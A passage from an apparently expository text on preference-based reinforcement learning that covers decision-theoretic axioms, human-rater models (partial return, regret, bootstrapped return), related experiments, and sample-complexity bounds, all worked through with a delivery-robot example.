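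Yet memorylessness holds, because putting the same reward in front of every run raises the average and leaves the variance unchanged, so no ranking changes. By Bowling and colleagues' theorem, memorylessness together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions would guarantee γ-indifference. Since γ-indifference fails, one of those conditions must fail too, and it is independence. The agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0.9. But if we mix each equally with a reward of 0, the agent prefers the mixture with 0.9, which scores 0.45 − 3 × 0.2025, or about −0.16, to the mixture with 1, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25.

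Bowling and colleagues suggest adding information to the state as a remedy. If the state records the first reward, an ordinary reward function can make "take the opposite" the best policy. But no reward function can reproduce the agent's ranking of all lotteries, because expected return always satisfies independence and the agent's ranking does not.

Pitis's dynamic consistency can hold throughout. If the state records the first reward and the judge counts it in the total, she ranks the four plans the same way before the first step and just after it, and changes her mind only when she learns the reward. But sequential consistency fails, because she ranks taking another 1 as worse when a first reward of 1 is only possible, and as better once it is certain.

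### Machina's defence

In 1989, Mark Machina argued that people who violate independence don't have to abandon their plans. The prediction that they will depends on the assumption that, when they choose later, they cut off the branches chance has ruled out and apply their original preferences to what remains. This is harmless for someone who satisfies independence, because the missing branches never affected the ranking, but for someone who violates it, it changes the preferences she acts on. In Machina's view, she should keep evaluating each option as part of the original lottery, including the risks she bore that did not materialize.

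An agent that follows this advice in the variance example keeps to its plan. After a first reward of 1, taking 0 completes a lottery in which both totals are 1, which scores 1. Taking another 1 completes a lottery with totals of 1 and 2, which scores only 0.75. Likewise, the mother with one treat keeps to the result of her toss.

Bowling and colleagues find sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence, and changing the odds shows why. Suppose the first reward had a 90 per cent chance of being 1, and the agent would have taken 1 after a 0. When a 1 arrives, taking another completes a lottery with a score of 1.9 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.63, while taking 0 gives a score of 1. This agent therefore takes the second 1, but the agent that faced even odds turns it down. The two agents have received the same reward and have the same options and tastes, yet they choose differently because a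 first reward of 0, which neither received, was less likely for one than for the other.

Whether that is reasonable depends on why the agent cares about the other branch. The mother has a reason to look back, because the toss makes her gift fair. An agent that simply dislikes uncertainty about its own total has a weaker reason, since it would give up a guaranteed point to reduce a risk that has already passed. But a company with many robots might want their results to be similar. If half the robots receive a first reward of 1, their totals will match the others' only if they keep to the plan and take 0.

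Machina's approach also requires more memory, since the agent has to know the original odds and what it planned to do in the branches that didn't occur. Even Pitis's historical prospects don't contain that plan, because they include only the history that occurred and the policy from that point on.

### Best plans without rewards

Agents that abandon their plans raise the more basic question of whether an optimal policy exists. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies this question with a model called the Direct Preference Process. The model has finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an environment that may respond to the entire history. It uses a preference relation over lotteries of complete runs instead of a reward function. A policy is optimal only if it does at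 least as well as any other policy after every history that can occur.

Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that such a policy exists. In a version of their counterexample, an agent twice chooses between a red and a blue button, and after each choice a lamp is on or off at random. The judge ranks lotteries by the average number of blue presses. Fewer is better, unless every run in a lottery begins with the agent pressing red and the lamp coming on, in which case more is better.

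At the start, no policy can guarantee that the lamp will come on, so the best plan is never to press blue. Once the agent has pressed red and the lamp is on, the best continuation is to press blue. No policy does both, so none is optimal. For the same reason, the variance-averse agent has no optimal policy, although its scores rank every pair of lotteries without cycles.

Colaço Carr and colleagues solve the problem by adding a condition they call consistency, which is a weak form of independence, not dynamic consistency. If A is no better than B, then a mixture of A and C must be no better than a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Mixing can therefore turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

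With this condition, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. The proof works backwards from the last step. After each history with one choice left, we pick the action whose lottery ranks highest. We then do the same one step earlier, taking the later choices as given, and continue to the start. Consistency ensures that improving what happens after one observation never makes the whole lottery worse, so these choices together form an optimal policy. It also means that a policy is optimal if no change to its action after a single history would improve it.

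None of this requires a reward function to exist. In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' examples, a judge considers any risk of a particular event unacceptable. She ranks lotteries that avoid the event by average utility and puts all others below them, ranked only by the event's probability.

Suppose the event is losing the robot. From West, taking the bridge and calling for help is better than taking the road, by 9.4 to 8. If we mix each plan equally with a certain loss, both mixtures carry a 50 per cent risk, so they tie. Independence requires the original preference to hold after mixing, so this ranking violates it and no reward function can express the ranking. But the preference never reverses, so an optimal policy still exists. Another of their examples breaks ties on one objective with a second, much like the lists of rewards in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, and violates continuity instead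 of independence.

Under the weaker condition, comparisons of plans from the start may not reveal later preferences to a learner. Suppose every route from West carried the same 1 per cent risk of losing the robot in the first minute. At the depot, the judge would be indifferent between the road and the bridge with a call for help. After a safe first minute, she would prefer the bridge plan. An optimal policy has to be best after the first minute too, so it has to match that preference. But if the learner's data covered only her comparisons of plans from the depot, it would contain no evidence of that preference.

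These results allow a policy to use the whole history. An agent with limited memory can behave optimally only if the same action is optimal after all histories of the same length that it can't tell apart. For example, suppose a robot's company will lose its contract after a third rescue in one week. If the robot can't remember how often it has called for help, it may be unable to tell when it should call again and when it should push on, and then no policy it can follow is optimal.

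## What people judge when they compare two recorded runs

A person who compares two recordings may judge the results, the quality of the robot's choices, or how things will probably go after the recording stops. Leaving the criterion unspecified can break asymmetry, as in the lucky bridge crossing. Which criterion raters use is also an empirical question, and it matters because the standard learning pipeline assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip.

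### Three models of the judge

Each model scores each of the two clips based on the judge's own reward function and puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip starts in state s₀, ends in state s_T and includes the actions a₀ to a_{T−1}.

The usual model scores a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it:

Σ R(sₜ,aₜ)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people go by regret instead, and prefer the clip with less of it:

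Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ)]

Here V\*(s) is the expected return of the best behaviour from s, and Q\*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Each term is the expected return lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one.

The third model, from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, uses the bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's estimate of what comes after the clip:

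Σ R(sₜ,aₜ) + V(s_T)

V has no star because it stands for whatever the judge expects, which may be wrong.

The table applies these formulas to four complete runs of the delivery robot from West. Nothing follows a complete run, so its bootstrapped return equals its partial return.

| Run from West | Partial and bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, direct arrival | 10 | 0 |
| Road | 8 | 1.4 |
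| Bridge, marsh, call for help | 4 | 0 |
| Bridge, marsh, push on | −20 | 24 |

All three models give the direct crossing a higher score than the road, by 2 points or by 1.4, so the rescue is a better test. A judge who compares results prefers the road to the rescue with probability 0.98, but one who compares regret prefers the rescue with probability 0.80, because the robot made the best choice at both steps and was unlucky.

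The regret formula assumes the best possible behaviour outside the recorded run, so a direct crossing has no regret even if the robot would have pushed on in the marsh. To penalise that plan, the judge has to replace the best continuation with the robot's own. If the robot can only push on, the bridge is worth 7 on average and the road 8, so the bridge run has a regret of 1 and the road run has none.

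Bootstrapped return differs from partial return when a clip stops early. If one clip ends just after the robot sets off over the bridge and another just after it sets off along the road, both partial returns are 0. For a judge who expects a call for help in the marsh, the bootstrapped return is 9.4 for the bridge clip and 8 for the road clip. For a judge who expects the robot to push on, it is 7 for the bridge clip and still 8 for the road clip.

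When nothing is left to chance, the value of an action is its reward plus the value of the next state. The intermediate values in the regret formula then cancel, which leaves

V\*(s₀) − [Σ R(sₜ,aₜ) + V\*(s_T)]

The part in brackets is a bootstrapped return. So if two clips start in the same state of a deterministic task, and the judge's estimates are correct, regret and bootstrapped return always rank them the same way. An experiment on such a task can show that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but not whether they mark a clip down for bad luck.

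### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on a deterministic task in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the run. Each move takes away 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface, and squares may contain a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that subtracts 1. The researchers recruited people online, explained the rewards as sums of money and let them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

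They measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to. A coin toss has a loss of 0.69 on their measure. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, where lower is better. In terms of probability, partial return gave people's answers a geometric average of about 54 per cent and regret about 57 per cent. That is a real difference but a small one, and neither model predicts people well. (People could also answer "same", and no model can beat a coin toss on those answers.)

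A second test held the difference in partial return constant across pairs. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3, so they were judging more than the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues illustrate why with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher partial return, but hardly anyone would choose it.

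The regret model also did better when the researchers used the answers to learn policies. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, it produced a nearly optimal policy more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. The comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help it. Without those pairs, its policies were worse than moving at random.

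This is good evidence against partial return as a description of how people judge short clips. It is much weaker evidence that people judge choices, because the task involved no luck. The correlation test also combined the values of the first and last squares into a single change in value, so it can't distinguish people who compare the van's route with the best possible one from people who just look at where the van ends up. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

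### Mistaking judgements of choices for rewards

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that systems built on partial return work at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. If the answers come from regret, the step scores that the standard pipeline fits to them are not rewards but optimal advantages:

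A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

This is the negative of a step's regret, so the best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number. For the delivery robot, the learner would find the following "rewards".

| Where the robot is | Best action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| West | Bridge, 0 | Road, −1.4 |
| East | Road, 0 | Bridge, −1 |
| Marsh | Call for help, 0 | Push on, −24 |

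An agent that maximises the sum of these numbers behaves optimally. It can get a total of 0 from any state by always choosing the best action, and any worse action lowers the total. Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, the mistake leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead, since it can pick the action with the highest number in each state, so running a full reinforcement learning algorithm on the numbers wastes computation.

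Real estimates contain errors, which can be more damaging. Suppose the learned numbers for setting off over the bridge and turning back add up to 0.1 instead of something negative. With no discount, an agent that treats them as rewards can keep collecting 0.1 by going back and forth, while one that treats them as advantages has no reason to add them up. Knox and colleagues find that the harm depends on the largest total the agent can collect on a route that returns to its starting point. Their experiments used artificial preferences generated from the regret model, so the results assume that people judge by regret rather than testing whether they do.

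The numbers in the table also depend on the environment in a way that rewards don't. If a flood makes the road the better route from West, the learned numbers are still 0 for the bridge and −1.4 for the road, so the robot keeps taking the bridge. As with a ranking of policies, the company would have to collect new answers.

### Teaching people what to judge

Researchers can also try to make people fit a preference model, instead of looking for the model that fits people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same van task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and gave a third group no special guidance.

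In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. No real system could do this, because it requires already knowing the reward function. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback. A follow-up used the same training but then asked about a different task involving a spaceship. In the last experiment, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

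The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with each model's noise-free predictions. The first figure in each pair is for the unguided group and the second is for the group steered towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
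| Teach it, then change the task | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

In all four experiments, the unguided group agreed more with regret than with partial return. People who were taught one of the two rules also agreed more with regret. On a scale from 1 to 7, those taught regret rated their agreement with it 6.3 on average, while those taught partial return rated their agreement with that rule 4.2.

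Even so, people can be taught to judge clips by their rewards. In the spaceship task, teaching people about regret did not change how well their answers agreed with it, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. They reported more difficulty concentrating than people taught about partial return. Rewording the question moved answers towards partial return by about ten percentage points, but people asked about immediate outcomes still took some account of where the van was heading.

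Closer agreement with the assumed preference model didn't always help the learner. After the training in the van task, answers that followed partial return led to comparatively poor policies, even though the learner correctly assumed partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to features of the reward function that can't be inferred from partial returns.

These results call for caution because each group had only nine or ten people. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the significance tests treat those answers as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording.

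Raters may also have a purpose that none of the three models includes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed their answers would train a system, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm. Such a rater might vote against a lucky bridge crossing to discourage the robot from trying it again, even though she was pleased to get her parcel.

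### Good choices and bad luck

To test whether people take bad luck into account, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the van task. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another, chosen at random. Entering is a good gamble when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close, but because the exit is random, a sensible choice can still turn out badly or a foolish one well.

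The researchers compared three questions, with ten people answering each. One was neutral, and one asked which path reflected better decision-making. They meant the third, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to draw attention to the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up. This focus corresponds to the change in expected return, which is the bootstrapped return under best play minus the value of the starting state.

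Neither of the two leading questions produced a significant shift towards its intended model. The third question did produce a significant shift, but towards the regret model. Being asked to imagine starting with a path may have made people think about which decision they would want to make. Each group had ten people, which is too few to conclude much more than that a question's wording can have unintended effects.

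Such studies can also go wrong in how they select participants. In the van experiments, the researchers discarded the data of anyone who ever preferred a clip ending in a collision with a sheep to one that didn't. This rule is reasonable when every collision is the driver's fault. But if a van can hit a sheep through bad luck after a good decision, the rule would remove people who judge purely by regret, the people a study of luck most needs to keep.

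People find it hard to ignore results when they evaluate a decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named this "outcome bias" in 1988. In their experiments, people rated decisions, including medical ones, more favourably when the outcome was good, even though they knew what the decision-maker had known at the time.

A rater with this bias fits neither model. Suppose she scores a run by its regret but adds 0.2 points for every point of the result. A direct crossing and a rescue both have zero regret, but the crossing now leads by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, and she picks it 77 per cent of the time. She still prefers the rescue to the road, though its lead falls from 1.4 points to 0.6. If she added more than 0.35 points per point of the result, she would prefer the road. A learner that treats her answers as judgements of choices alone must attribute her preference for the crossing over the rescue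 to a difference in choices. The only choice the two runs don't share is the call for help, so the learner may give that call too low a value, although it was the right thing to do.

For language models, the distinction rarely matters when a judge compares two single answers to the same prompt, where luck in the environment plays no part. The regret of an answer is the score of the best possible answer minus its own, so the two models make identical predictions. The distinction matters more when a language model works as an agent over many steps. Suppose one agent deletes a folder without checking its contents, which turn out to be worthless, while another checks first and takes longer. Someone who looks only at the final state of the computer will prefer the faster run, but someone who reads the steps may not. The company that deploys the agent needs to know whether its raters read the steps,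 because an agent that deletes folders without checking may later delete something important. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models in such long tasks, but they tested people only on grids.

### When the judge is wrong about the world

Regret and bootstrapped return both depend on what the judge believes about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy show that this dependence can mislead a learner about what the judge wants. In their example, the judge wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. If she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid reappears on the right, she may prefer a clip in which it moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that knows the grid has walls, and assumes she knows it too, concludes that she values the robot being on the left.

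The same thing can happen with the delivery robot. Suppose a judge believes that the bridge from West leads to the marsh 40 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. She thinks the bridge is worth 7.6, so if she judges by regret, she puts the road ahead by 0.4 points. A learner that knows the true figure has to find rewards that explain this. If a road delivery is worth 8 and a rescue 4, a direct bridge delivery must be worth x, where

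0.9x + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6

This gives x = 8 instead of 10. The learner has turned her false belief about the bridge into a preference about deliveries that she doesn't have, and the robot will take the road.

Bootstrapped returns can separate the judge's rewards from her false belief. Suppose she has the same belief but scores clips by their rewards plus what she expects to follow. When she sees complete runs, she prefers a direct bridge delivery to a road delivery by 2 points. When the clips stop just after the robot sets off, she prefers the road by 0.4 points. A learner that fits R and V separately can fit both preferences by giving the direct delivery its full 10 points and recording 7.6 as her estimate of the robot's prospects on the bridge. It can then discard the estimate and plan with the rewards and the true probabilities.

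Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this. They first assume that some reward function represents the judge's preferences between lotteries over endless runs. Their second assumption, the alignment axiom, connects these preferences with her choices between clips. It requires that there is some policy π and some picture P of how the environment works such that, for all clips τ and τ′,

she prefers τ to τ′ if and only if she prefers "τ, then π in P" to "τ′, then π in P".

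She imagines how each clip will continue and compares the completed lotteries. P may be wrong and π may be a poor policy, but she has to use the same π and P for every clip.

Given these assumptions, some pair of functions R and V explains all her choices between clips. In any such pair, R also represents her preferences between lotteries over endless runs. Her beliefs affect V, but they can change R only by adding the same constant to every step, which doesn't matter when all runs are endless.

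The result requires her to believe that a clip has no permanent effect on how often the robot visits each state. That is plausible if the robot returns to a depot after every delivery, but not if pushing on through the marsh may destroy the company's only robot. The axiom also excludes judges who go by partial return, since they give no weight to what happens after the clip. Marklund and Van Roy include these judges by adding an imaginary state in which nothing more is gained or lost. The judges then behave as if every clip led straight to that state.

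A simulation used two artificial judges who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew about the walls, and the other believed that the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The judges often disagreed about clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the reward range. Larger values of V, the judge's estimate of the future, slowed learning because they outweighed the rewards. Choosing clips that ended in the same state removed this problem, since V was then the same for both clips.

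Which model the learner should use depends on how people judge.

| The judge goes by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Recovers her goal | May fail | Recovers her goal |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Recovers her goal | Recovers her goal | Recovers her goal |
| Regret, with false beliefs | May fail | May fail | May fail |
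| Bootstrapped return | May fail | May fail | Recovers her goal |

The table follows Marklund and Van Roy, who assume unlimited data and a learner that knows how the environment works. In the second row, "her goal" means her ranking of policies in the actual environment, which may not hold in a changed one. Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it doesn't help with judges who measure regret and have false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy tested no human judges, and the experiments with the van don't supply the missing evidence. In the deterministic ones, regret and bootstrapped return were too closely related to tell apart, and the researchers had carefully taught everyone how the task worked, so few people had false beliefs.

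### From clips to prospects

The alignment axiom is close to Pitis's position. A judge who satisfies it compares runs by what has happened so far, the last state, and a plan to follow from there. Together, these make up a prospect with a recorded past. If people judge clips this way, they already form preferences over something like prospects, but nobody knows which plan they have in mind.

The experiments don't show that people judge the robot's plan, since participants saw only the path it took. Regret, as Knox and colleagues define it, compares every choice with the best possible behaviour, whatever the robot would have done. Modelling a judge who cares about the robot's actual plan would require a different formula.

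Two questions about the delivery robot would separate these possibilities. The first shows the same direct crossing twice, with different captions. One caption states that the robot would have called for help in the marsh, and the other that it would have pushed on. All three models predict an even split, because the recordings are identical. Someone who judges the prospect from West prefers the recording with the call-for-help caption by 2.4 points and should pick it about 92 per cent of the time.

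The second question shows two robots with the same plan, to call for help if stuck. One crosses directly and the other is rescued. Someone who judges by prospects or by regret has no preference, while someone who judges by results almost always picks the crossing. Before answering either question, people would have to know how often the bridge leads to the marsh, and the researchers would have to check that people believed the captions. Someone who ignored the captions would split her answers evenly on the first question, as would someone who had read them and didn't care.

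## What each choice costs in comparisons and in what can be recovered

A company that learns from comparisons pays for every answer, so the number of answers each kind of object requires matters. Suppose a small environment has 5 states, 2 actions in each state and runs of 5 steps. A deterministic stationary policy picks one action in every state, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such policies and 5 × 32 = 160 pairs of a starting state and a policy. Each step of a run is one of 10 state-action pairs, so there are up to 10⁵ = 100,000 different runs.

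There are n! ways to order n items. In the worst case, each yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so finding the right one takes at least log₂(n!) answers.

| Object | How many | Minimum number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 7 |
| Policies | 32 | 118 |
| Pairs of a state and a policy | 160 | 946 |
| Runs | 100,000 | About 1.5 million |

The figure for pairs understates the number of prospects, because Pitis's theory also covers plans that depend on history. Over five steps from a known state, such a plan must specify an action for 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 situations. There are therefore 2⁷⁸¹ possible plans, a number with 236 digits.

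No learner sorts 100,000 runs one by one. If the judge scores a run by adding up a reward for each step, 10 numbers determine the whole ranking. Runs that contain the same steps in a different order tie, which leaves 2,002 distinct kinds of run. No choice of the 10 rewards can produce most of the possible orderings of these kinds, so the minimum from the counting argument drops from 1.5 million answers to at most about 150.

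The consistency conditions justify this reduction. Under additivity the learner needs only 10 rewards, and under memorylessness it needs 10 rewards and 10 multipliers. Pitis's axioms justify a similar reduction for prospects, because a reward and a discount for each of the 10 steps are enough to value any plan once we know the transition probabilities. A learner that assumes these conditions when they don't hold will need few answers, but it may get the ranking wrong.

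### Noisy answers and regret

Close comparisons take more answers when the judge is noisy. A Bradley–Terry judge who compares two runs 0.1 points apart picks the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time, so it takes about 1,100 answers to identify it with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the gap quadruples that number.

Theorists usually measure how efficiently a learner uses comparisons by its regret over T rounds (T no longer denotes the transition function). In each round, the learner runs two policies and the judge compares the two runs. That round's regret is the best policy's expected score minus the average of the two policies' expected scores. If total regret grows like √T, average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

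*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an early guarantee of this kind, assuming additive rewards. Its learner represents a run by counting how often each possible step occurs, which takes 10 counts in the small environment. It keeps separate probability distributions over the rewards and the transitions. In each round, it draws two guesses from these distributions, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and receives a preference between the two runs.

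Novoseller and colleagues prove that the average regret approaches zero in the long run. The proof assumes that the probability of preferring a run is ½ plus a constant times its lead in total reward, instead of following the Bradley–Terry curve. They also point out a drawback specific to comparisons: the learner incurs regret for both runs but learns about rewards only from the difference between them, so it learns nothing about rewards from two runs with the same 10 counts.

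Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, drop the assumption that rewards add up step by step. In their model, the score of a run is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to find the weights. A feature can describe the whole run, such as whether it includes a third call for help, so the best policy may depend on history. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most of the order of

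S·H·d·log(T/δ)·√T

where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in a run, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 5 states, 5 steps and 10 features, S·H·d is 250. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, no learner can have a regret above 5T. Ignoring the logarithm and constant factors, the bound is therefore informative only after 2,500 rounds.

When the learner doesn't know the transitions, the bound becomes

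(√d + H² + S)·√(d·T) + √(S·A·T·H)

where A is the number of actions. In the small environment, this is about 112√T, which is less than the 250√T for the easier problem. Not knowing the transitions can't really make learning cheaper, so these formulas are ceilings that may lie far above the true cost.

The square root also appears when learners receive numerical rewards instead of comparisons. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a lower bound for this case. Over K runs, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(H³·S·A·K) in every environment, with the bound capped at the trivial limit of H·K.

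### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Running a simulated robot may cost almost nothing, while a person's answer is expensive. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, therefore count runs and questions separately. They place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. Run any policy once and keep the recording as a reference.
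2. Keep track of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm needs a score for a new run, check whether these functions roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference run. If they do, return that number without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, ask for many comparisons of the new run with the reference run. Convert the share of wins into a difference in score, and discard the functions that don't fit.

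The algorithm needs as many runs as it would with numerical rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in those rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how many runs the algorithm needs. In one result, where the judge compares single steps by their immediate rewards, the learner needs about H³·S·A/ε² runs and H²·S²·A²/(α²·ε²) questions to find a policy within ε of the best. Here α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in score into probabilities. With ε = 0.5, the small environment requires 5,000 runs and 10,000/α² questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

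Wang and colleagues also consider judges who rank K runs at a time, which can reduce the number of questions by a factor of about K. But this reduction depends on a person who ranks several copies of the same two runs judging each pair of copies independently, which Wang and colleagues consider improbable. A similar doubt applies to the repeated questions in step 4 if one person answers them all.

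All of this requires the judge's answers to reflect a utility. When they don't, Wang and colleagues look for a Nash policy instead. If the judge considers only the final states of two runs, two learners can compete, with the judge's answer as their reward. They need about S²·A·H³/ε² rounds and the same number of questions, where ε now measures the result's distance from an equilibrium. The slope α doesn't appear because the learners never convert answers into scores.

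If the judge compares whole runs, the number of comparisons needed depends on how much the learner can assume about her preferences. The 100,000 runs form about 5 billion pairs, and unless some assumption connects them, her answer about one pair doesn't help predict her answers about the others.

### Lopsided comparisons

A small slope α can make these guarantees useless. For a Bradley–Terry judge, the slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she prefers the first run. The slope is 0.25 for two equally good runs, but about one in ten trillion for a direct bridge delivery (10) against a robot lost in the marsh (−20), because she almost always prefers the delivery. Longer runs can differ more in total value, so the slope can be smaller. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, 1/α² is about 23,000 for runs of 5 steps and 485 million for runs of 10.

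Pacchiano and colleagues use κ for the inverse of the smallest slope. κ doesn't appear in their headline bounds, but *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their result as κ·d·√T. The 2025 paper's own bound is √(κ·d³·T), ignoring logarithms, which is smaller whenever κ is greater than d. For the delivery robot, this reduces the factor due to κ from ten trillion to about three million, which is still too large for the bound to be useful.

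Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local slope could replace the slope over the whole range. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves a result of this kind for bandits, which are problems with a single step. The main term of its regret bound depends on the slope near the best option, and κ affects only a lower-order term. As the learner improves, it mostly compares good options with one another, and the slope is steep there. The paper concludes that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as learning from rewards. This improves on the older dependence on κ, but it doesn't settle the question for longer runs, where, unlike in a bandit, the agent can reach the marsh by bad luck.

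Other work extends the guarantees to new settings. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) gives a regret bound for models in which similar situations have similar values. Its learner adds random noise to its estimates, which makes them too optimistic in about one run in six, so it tries options it would otherwise neglect. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) compares each new run with one from a fixed reference policy. Its bound counts uncertainty about the environment twice, once for each run, and uncertainty about the judge's preference once for the pair.

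### Finding one good policy

Total regret penalises every bad run during learning. A company that trains its robot in a simulator cares only about the policy it finally installs. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study this problem for a learner that starts with a set of old comparisons and can then ask K new questions. Like Novoseller and colleagues' learner, it draws two guesses in each round and compares runs of the two resulting policies. With probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, the final policy falls short of the best by no more than the square root of

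[10·δ₂·S²·A·H³·ln(2KSA/δ₁) + 3·S·A·H²·ε²] / [2K·(1 + ln(SAH/δ₁)) − ln(SAH/δ₁)]

Here ε and δ₂ describe the old data, which must be good enough to produce a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Suppose δ₁ is 0.05, δ₂ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5. In the small environment, where a run is worth at most 5 points, the bound is 2.3 points after 1,000 questions and 0.8 after 10,000. If the old data were nearly worthless, with δ₂ close to 1, the bound after 1,000 questions would be about 7 points, which is more than any run is worth and so guarantees nothing. Apart from a logarithm, the main term depends on the ratio δ₂/K, so reducing δ₂ tenfold cuts the number of new questions needed by about 90%.

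Comparisons at every step have a different rate. For the recommendation page that offers two options in each state, *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* proves that the best achievable regret with known transitions is, apart from logarithms, the smaller of H·T and

(H³·S·K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

where K is now the number of options in each state. Halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes, instead of four. The learner has to spend some of its visits on random pairs, although a single random comparison contributes to the estimates for all K options. If the pair on offer didn't affect the next state, the bound would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 1.7 for 5 steps. Not knowing the transitions adds only terms that grow more slowly. But the slower rate doesn't show that comparing options is worse than comparing runs, because this model lets preferences change between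 episodes and measures loss by Borda scores.

### Why policy comparisons are hard to reuse

Suppose a learner treats the 32 policies in the small environment as separate items and estimates the win rate for each of the 496 pairs. Estimating one win rate to within five percentage points takes about 384 comparisons, so estimating all of them takes about 190,000. If a new history-dependent policy is then added, comparing it with the other 32 takes about 12,000 more. Without an assumption that connects the new policy to the old ones, earlier results, such as policy 4 usually beating policy 9, can't be used to estimate the new policy's win rates.

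A learner with step rewards can evaluate the new policy without asking anyone, as long as it knows the transitions and the old data include the steps that the policy takes. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* makes this precise for a fixed set of recorded runs. The error that comes from the learned reward is at most

√(H·C·V)

where V is the variance of the reward model's error over the recorded runs, and C measures how poorly the data cover the policy's steps. If the data contain all 10 steps equally often, no policy can take a step more than 10 times as often as the data do. A particular run, by contrast, could be 100,000 times as common under the new policy as in the data. Additive rewards allow the learner to rely on the coverage of steps instead of whole runs.

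A learner that compares policies through recordings can still reuse the judge's answers if it keeps the recordings and models the judge's preferences between runs. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a policy by the average features of its runs, so the weights they learn from runs also score new policies. They then define the probability of preferring one policy to another by putting the two average scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a different number from the win rate. From West, the plan to take the bridge and push on in the marsh has a lower average score than the road, so the formula gives it a 0.27 probability of being preferred, yet its runs win 79 per cent of the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry judge. A company that mixed the two kinds of answer in one data set would record opposite preferences for this pair under the same label.

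### Rewards that no comparison can separate

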